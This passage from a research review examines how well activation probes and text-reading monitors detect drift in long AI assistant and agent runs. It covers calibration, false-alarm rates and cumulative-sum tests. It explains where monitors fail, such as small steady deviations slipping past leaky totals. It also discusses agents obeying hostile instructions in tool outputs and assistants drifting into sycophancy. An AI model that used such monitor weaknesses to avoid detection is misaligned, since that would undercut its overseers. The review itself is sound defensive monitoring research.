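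If two such directions share only a common component and are otherwise unrelated, a direction from one wording has a cosine similarity of 0.61 with that component. Averaging the directions from ten wordings raises the similarity to 0.93. Teams that extract persona vectors already use several wordings of the instruction, but they typically put them all at the start of a conversation, so the average can still depend on that position.

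Varying the length of the training contexts probably helps too. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) cites a finding by Obeso and colleagues that probes trained on long answers also work on short ones, but not the other way around. Varied training protects only against the kinds of change it covers, though. Lampinen and colleagues trained a direction that held up under opposite day, but the two conversations still reversed it about as much as they had reversed the simpler direction.

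A developer can also check a direction by asking questions with known answers in a copy of the conversation, which would catch a general breakdown. Lampinen and colleagues used an unsupervised method to find factuality directions and kept the 70 that classified at least 90% of general questions correctly with no conversation in the context. After a long conversation, many of the 70 did worse than chance on the same questions. But general questions would have missed the reversals in the main experiment, where classifications reversed on questions about the conversation's topic and stayed stable on general ones. The check therefore needs questions about the conversation's topic, which are hard to write when the topic is something like machine consciousness.

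Asking the model a test question changes its activations. Martorell and Bianchi took readings at the start of a model's answer to an inserted rating question and at the start of its reply to the user's actual next message. The two readings typically differed by 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the last reply shifted the readings as much as a question about the model's feelings. Readings taken after a test question can show whether a direction still separates the answers, but they shouldn't be treated as readings of the undisturbed conversation.

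The most thorough remedy is to calibrate separately at several points in the conversation. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) did something close to this by fitting a new direction for agreement at each turn of a discussion. Directions from neighbouring turns were the most alike, and directions became more similar from turn to turn as the discussion went on. If that is typical, most of the change happens early, and a developer might need several calibration points in the first few turns but few after that. The paper settled on a single direction fitted on all the turns together, which is simpler but less accurate if the direction does rotate.

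Checking that the readings stay in their usual range is not enough to show that a direction has kept its meaning. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) followed projections into a fixed set of directions over 15 turns. The overall size of the projections stayed stable, but in two of three models the classes became harder to tell apart within those directions, by more than the limit the researchers had set in advance. Calibration therefore has to measure the gap between examples with and without the trait at each depth in the conversation.

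Both kinds of example also have to be equally common at each point in a conversation. Otherwise a probe can score well just by estimating how far the conversation has gone. In the conversations Kamiński and colleagues studied, position relative to the total length alone had an AUROC of 0.934, as good as the retrained probes. When they compared only conversations at the same turn, the probes' AUROC fell to between 0.76 and 0.86.

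Late reference conversations may already contain the drift that the developer wants to detect. Suppose the average reading in ordinary conversations is 12 at turn 1 and 9 at turn 100. Using 9 as the baseline for turn 100 corrects for the drop if it is a harmless effect of length, but hides real drift if the assistants have changed. The readings alone can't show the cause of the drop, so someone has to judge the late replies without relying on them.

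Examples of the opposite behaviour can also run out. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* has no results for the model Ministral after turn 4, because fewer than five disagreements remained. An assistant that agrees two hundred times in a row would provide no disagreements at all. With Martorell and Bianchi's procedure, a developer can get around this by instructing the model to disagree at turn 200, removing the instruction, and measuring whether the sycophancy reading falls.

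## How accurate are these detectors, and do they find anything that reading the text misses?

No collection of long trajectories has reliable labels for which ones are off-distribution, so nobody knows how accurately detectors find them. Labeling them is hard because a trajectory is off-distribution only relative to a particular reference, and someone who reads 200 ordinary replies may not notice what is odd about them as a group. Researchers therefore test detectors on something easier to label.

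The substitute a study uses for drift determines what its accuracy figure means. Zhang and colleagues tested for a change of domain, such as film reviews among newsgroup posts. Lu and colleagues looked at whether the model gave harmful answers, Seligmann and colleagues at whether a robot failed, and *ContextEcho* at how a judge model rated the answers. The last three measure results, which can easily be good despite drift or bad without it, since an agent can complete its task in a very strange way or fail in a very common one.

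| | Probability methods | Distance methods | Direction methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference needed | Scores from conversations of similar length, or a second model | Activations from many familiar texts in the same format | Contrasting responses, plus readings from the default assistant |
| Access needed | Token probabilities | Activations | Activations |
| Validated on | Changes of domain, odd sentence pairs | Hidden second modes, backdoors, jailbreaks, robot failures | Requested trait levels, jailbreaks, attack requests |
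| Longest context tested | About 10,000 tokens of continuous text | Short conversations | About 20 exchanges for characters, a million tokens for attack requests |
| Main confound | The model adapts to its context | Changes of format or language | The subject of the latest message, and directions that change meaning |

Even the million-token prompts don't test drift, because they hid short requests in unrelated code.

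### False alarms over two hundred turns

The first section's 87% chance of a false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the detector's false positive rate per turn (1%) and n is the number of turns (200), assuming independent errors. An operator who accepts false alarms in 1% of ordinary conversations of that length needs p = 1 − 0.99^(1/200), or about 0.005% per turn (one turn in 20,000).

False alarms on neighbouring turns are usually correlated, which makes the rate per turn a poor predictor of the rate per conversation. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that if nothing is assumed about how turns depend on each other, a false-alarm rate of p per turn over n turns is compatible with any rate per conversation from p to np, capped at 1. For a 1% rate over 200 turns, the range is 1% to 100%. If false alarms come in blocks of 20 consecutive turns, a 200-turn conversation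 has ten independent chances of one, and the rate per conversation is 9.6%. If the detector instead raises no false alarms in 95% of conversations and flags a fifth of the turns in the rest, the rate per conversation is 5%, but users in those conversations get about 40 false alarms each.

The simplest remedy is to calibrate on whole trajectories. The developer records the highest score in each ordinary trajectory and sets the threshold so that few of these maxima exceed it, which accounts for the correlation within each trajectory. But each trajectory then counts as only one example. Gao calculates that a developer needs at least 59 independent ordinary trajectories to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. By the same formula, a rate of 1% requires 299 trajectories.

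### Adding up weak evidence

A detector whose threshold is set to flag one ordinary turn in 20,000 rarely flags turns affected by a small, lasting change. Suppose the scores on ordinary turns follow a bell curve and drift raises every score by one standard deviation. The threshold is 3.9 standard deviations above the ordinary mean, so after the shift only about one turn in 520 exceeds it.

Cumulative-sum tests, which factories use to notice a machine going slowly out of adjustment, do much better. They keep a running total:

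Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is the turn's score in standard deviations from the reference mean and k is an allowance that pulls the total back towards zero when nothing is wrong. The test raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold h. A standard approximation gives these values for k = 0.5, independent turns and the same shift of one standard deviation:

| Threshold h | False alarm within 200 ordinary turns | Average delay after drift begins |
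|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45% | 8 turns |
| 5 | 19% | 10 turns |
| 8 | 1% | 16 turns |

The delay grows much more slowly than the false alarm rate falls, so a monitor that can wait 16 turns can have far fewer false alarms. But the allowance k has to be smaller than the drift. In the earlier example, each agreement lay only 0.33 standard deviations from the mean, so with k = 0.5 the total would stay at zero through all two hundred agreements. With k = 0.1 and a threshold of 29, which keeps false alarms below 1%, the test would detect the pattern after about 125 replies.

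Correlation between scores causes more false alarms in this test, although it reduces them for a simple threshold. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.9 that decays geometrically, sums over long stretches have a standard deviation about 4.4 times as large as they would with independent turns. A threshold of 8 would then produce a false alarm in most ordinary 200-turn conversations. The developer again has to set the threshold h from whole reference trajectories, using the highest total that each one reaches.

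### A good AUROC can come with a useless alarm

Gao tested turning scores into alarms on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent's tools return text containing hostile instructions. The agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, attempted each case ten times. A monitor predicted whether the agent, having just received the hostile text, would carry out the instruction.

A monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922 on single attempts. Gao then used harmless attempts to set a threshold that should flag at most 5% of cases, and the monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out an instruction. A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss every such case because a strict threshold depends only on the highest-scoring ordinary cases. If 10 of 100 ordinary trajectories score above every drifted one and the other 90 score below every drifted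 one, the AUROC is 0.9, but any threshold that catches a drifted trajectory also flags at least 10% of the ordinary ones.

Thresholds also carried over badly to new tasks. Thresholds meant to keep false alarms to at most 10% produced 18.7% for a monitor that used the last token's activations and 20.0% for one that combined activations with text. Gao calculates that a false-alarm rate like 18.7% would occur by chance less than twice in 1,000 if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The test set was small, with two fewer positive cases than the plan required, so the detection rates are rough.

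Even a good detector is hard to use when drift is rare. If one trajectory in 1,000 drifts, a detector that catches 80% of drifting trajectories and wrongly flags 1% of the others raises about 12 false alarms for every correct one.

### Monitors that read only the text

The best results on drift in agent runs come from a monitor that doesn't use the agent's internals. The monitor, described in *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026), checks whether the run so far still matches the task the user authorised. A language model first lists what the task requires. At each step, it fills in a form about the latest action, given the task, recent history and a record of progress. Fixed formulas then use the form to calculate how far the agent has deviated on three scales: staying within its role, pursuing the goal, and basing its actions on evidence it has seen.

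The monitor combines these into a deviation uₜ between 0 and 1.25 and keeps a leaky total, sₜ = 0.85·sₜ₋₁ + uₜ. It raises an alarm if a single deviation passes 0.75, the total passes 0.65, or certain combinations of warning signs appear.

When the two larger of the three models filled in the form, F1 for drift was above 93% on desktop, finance and medical-records tasks, and the monitor flagged at most 4.2% of ordinary runs. But these runs had only 2 to 18 steps, with an average of 7.9. The researchers created the drift by giving the agent a new instruction partway through, so the drift began at a definite step. The monitor typically raised the alarm at that step or the next.

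A harder test used runs that appeared to make progress while leaving requirements unmet, or that continued after the task was finished. Every step in these runs could look reasonable, so this is closer to a test of global novelty. F1 ranged from 0 to 98.4% across models and tasks, with a median of 18.2%. Results were best on desktop tasks, where the screen usually shows whether the work is done.

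He and colleagues also compared judges given one step, three steps or the complete record. Averaged over all models and tasks, the judges' F1 scores for drift were 28.6%, 32.3% and 29.5% respectively, against 86.2% for the researchers' own monitor. These scores don't rule out that reading the whole trajectory helps, because the judges had to say whether the run was safe, and an agent can leave its task without doing anything unsafe. A fairer comparison would give a judge the whole record and ask whether the agent was still doing its task.

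Another monitor in the comparison flagged a run if any step looked wrong. It caught more of the hard cases but also flagged 96.6% of ordinary runs, even though the runs averaged only eight steps.

In a separate experiment, He and colleagues tried to recognise drifting runs from individual steps. The uncertainty of a language model's predictions was close to chance, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.56, and the best of nine measures reached 0.73. Scores for role, goal and evidence reached at least 0.97 on the same runs. The models that assigned the goal and evidence scores were also given the earlier steps, so part of the gain probably came from that extra context.

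*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) is a simpler tool for coding agents whose internals users can't access. It compares each user message with short descriptions of good and bad working habits. The drift score is the message's similarity to the nearest good descriptions minus its similarity to the nearest bad ones. Because the score doesn't use the assistant's replies or the whole trajectory, the assistant could change completely without affecting it.

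The accuracy claims are also weak. Wang, who works on the tool, reports an AUROC of 0.92, up from 0.84 before adding ten descriptions based on the tool's mistakes on the same test set. The abstract gives 0.83 on separate data from real sessions, but the body of the paper says those results are still to come. Putting the tool's warnings into six models' prompts didn't significantly improve their behaviour overall, although the models were slightly better at not inventing past agreements.

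Neither tool is likely to catch the assistant that agrees two hundred times. The leaky total in the monitor by He and colleagues loses half of any deviation in about four steps, and a steady deviation below 0.0975 per step never pushes it past the threshold. But a text monitor could easily find this pattern if someone thought to look for it. A language model could label each reply as agreement or disagreement, and a program could count the agreements and compare the total with other conversations of the same length. Two hundred agreements would lie 4.7 standard deviations above the mean, as in the activation example. Internal measurements would have an advantage only for patterns that nobody had thought to count or that are hard to label from the text.

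### Activations and text on the same runs

In principle, an ideal reader can't learn anything new from activations. They are a fixed function of the model's weights and the text it has processed, so anyone with both can recompute them. Gao proves that a monitor with unlimited ability and the complete text, including any hidden system prompt or reasoning, does at least as well as one with activations alone. Activations may still help real monitors, which have limited ability and time.

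Gao compared the monitors directly in four settings. The table shows the share of cases each monitor caught in three of those settings, with thresholds meant to allow at most 5% false alarms.

| What the monitor had to predict | Text | Activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a user's message is high-stakes | 37.8% | 50.0% | 64.2% |
| Whether the model will refuse a request | 61.3% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
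| Whether an agent will obey a hostile instruction | 5.3% | 5.3% | 2.6% |

Activations clearly improved the first two predictions, but both concern single inputs, and the text monitor for high-stakes messages used only simple features of the wording. For agents, the text monitor also used forecasts from a larger language model, and adding activations brought no measurable improvement. Each monitor in the last row made only one or two detections, so that result doesn't rule out a useful gain.

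The fourth setting comes closest to a long trajectory. An agent carried out tasks on a business website, averaging about 13 actions per run, and the monitor predicted before each action whether the task would fail. The AUROC was 0.850 for text alone, 0.874 for activations alone and 0.871 for both together. The gain from adding activations to text was too small to distinguish from zero. Gao set no threshold because only 23 independent groups of ordinary runs were available for calibration, well short of the 59 needed.

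*Doomed from the Start* (2026) is more favourable to internals. It uses a probe to stop agent runs that are likely to fail. In one test on a shopping website, with both monitors set to the same target, the probe gave savings of 41.6%, compared with 9.9% for a monitor that used simple features of the agent's behaviour. Adding those features to the probe did not improve the result. The activations therefore contain more useful information than the chosen features, but a language model reading the run might have found the same information. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026), however, reports that activations alone were not sufficient for monitoring agents across three model families.

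Older comparisons between activation probes and language models that read the text used single prompts. In preliminary tests, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that activation probes recognised harmful prompts better than several larger models did. A text reader can overlook more in a long trajectory. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested text monitors on agent runs of up to 64 turns and found that two of seven monitors that were almost perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones. An activation monitor might do better on long sessions, but it would have to be tested on the same runs, since probes also fail on long inputs when they combine activations across tokens poorly.

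Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested whether a monitor needs activations from the original run. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, they asked models for moral judgements and included a hint about the user's preferred answer. Monitors then predicted whether the hint had changed the model's answer. Some monitors used activations from the original conversation, while others used activations from the same model processing an altered version of it.

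Monitors using the original activations had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Putting the same words in a different format or adding a system prompt lowered this by at most a few hundredths, and the best altered version was never more than 0.014 behind. Paraphrasing the user's message lowered it more, to between 0.87 and 0.91. A simple probability measure, the gap between the model's log-probabilities for the two answers, reached 0.92 to 0.96. However, it was much less reliable on questions where paraphrasing changed the effect of the hint, and the original activations had their largest advantages on those questions.

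An operator checking for drift can save the transcript and compute the readings later. Oldfield and colleagues replayed the exact text and got almost the same results as with live activations. But all their main monitors used activations from the same model, so the study doesn't compare internals with a separate reader of the text. The models also gave one-token answers, which are very different from a coding session.

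*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studies tools that translate activations into sentences. Its review of related work finds that access to internals helped less than researchers had hoped when the transcript alone was enough to determine the answer. If the same is true of drift, activations would help most where the text is ambiguous, for example when an assistant agrees with a user who may or may not be right.

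Efficiency may be a better reason than accuracy to use activations. The monitor by He and colleagues used roughly 4,000 to 5,000 tokens per step, so a session of 5,000 steps would use at least 20 million. Gao found that recording one layer's activations in a 7-billion-parameter model caused no measurable delay when the model processed one request at a time. An operator could screen every turn with activations and have a language model read only the suspicious trajectories.

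### What developers use activations for

The examples from developers involve narrower targets than drift. Oldfield and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the report that accompanies the model, as an example of using activations to detect hostile instructions in an agent's input. Kramár and colleagues built probes for Google's Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Both targets can appear in one short passage, so detecting them would be weak evidence that the same monitors could track a gradual change over thousands of steps.

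### An experiment that could settle the question

A convincing test would use an open model that generates its own long runs, because *ContextEcho* measured models continuing runs they had not generated. At several points in each run, researchers would copy it and give the copy a fixed set of tasks. Judges from several developers would compare the results with those from a fresh context, without seeing any internal readings. A run would count as drifted if the behaviour differed by more than a margin chosen in advance.

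A test would need to pair each drifted run with one that hasn't drifted and has the same length, topic and tools. Otherwise a detector could succeed by recognising long runs or emotional topics instead of drift.

Shuffling the turns would show whether a detector responds to the order of events. It wouldn't remove every global pattern, because a conversation with two hundred agreements would still have all of them. To remove that too, the researchers could replace each reply with one from a different ordinary conversation at the same depth. The conversation would then have about 20 disagreements, and each reply would still be ordinary on its own. The replies would no longer fit the questions, so the paired ordinary conversations would need their replies replaced in the same way.

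The text baseline should be a strong language model that reads the whole trajectory, has the same reference runs and training labels as the activation monitor, and answers the same question. A second copy should see only the last few turns. If the full-trajectory model catches runs that the second copy misses, the novelty in those runs is visible only across the whole trajectory. The value of the internals is how much the full-trajectory model improves when it also receives the activation scores. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* calls this improvement the black-to-white boost.

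The main result should be the share of drifted runs caught at a false alarm rate of 1% per trajectory, along with the detection delay. Setting the threshold for that rate requires at least 299 ordinary runs, and checking it requires additional ones. Distinguishing a 70% detection rate from a 60% one would take about 350 drifted runs per monitor, or usually fewer if both monitors score the same runs. The researchers should choose the layers, pooling and threshold rule on some models and apply them to others, extracting new directions where necessary. Fixing all such choices beforehand and using the test set only once, as in Gao's procedure, would prevent them from picking whichever combination happened to work.
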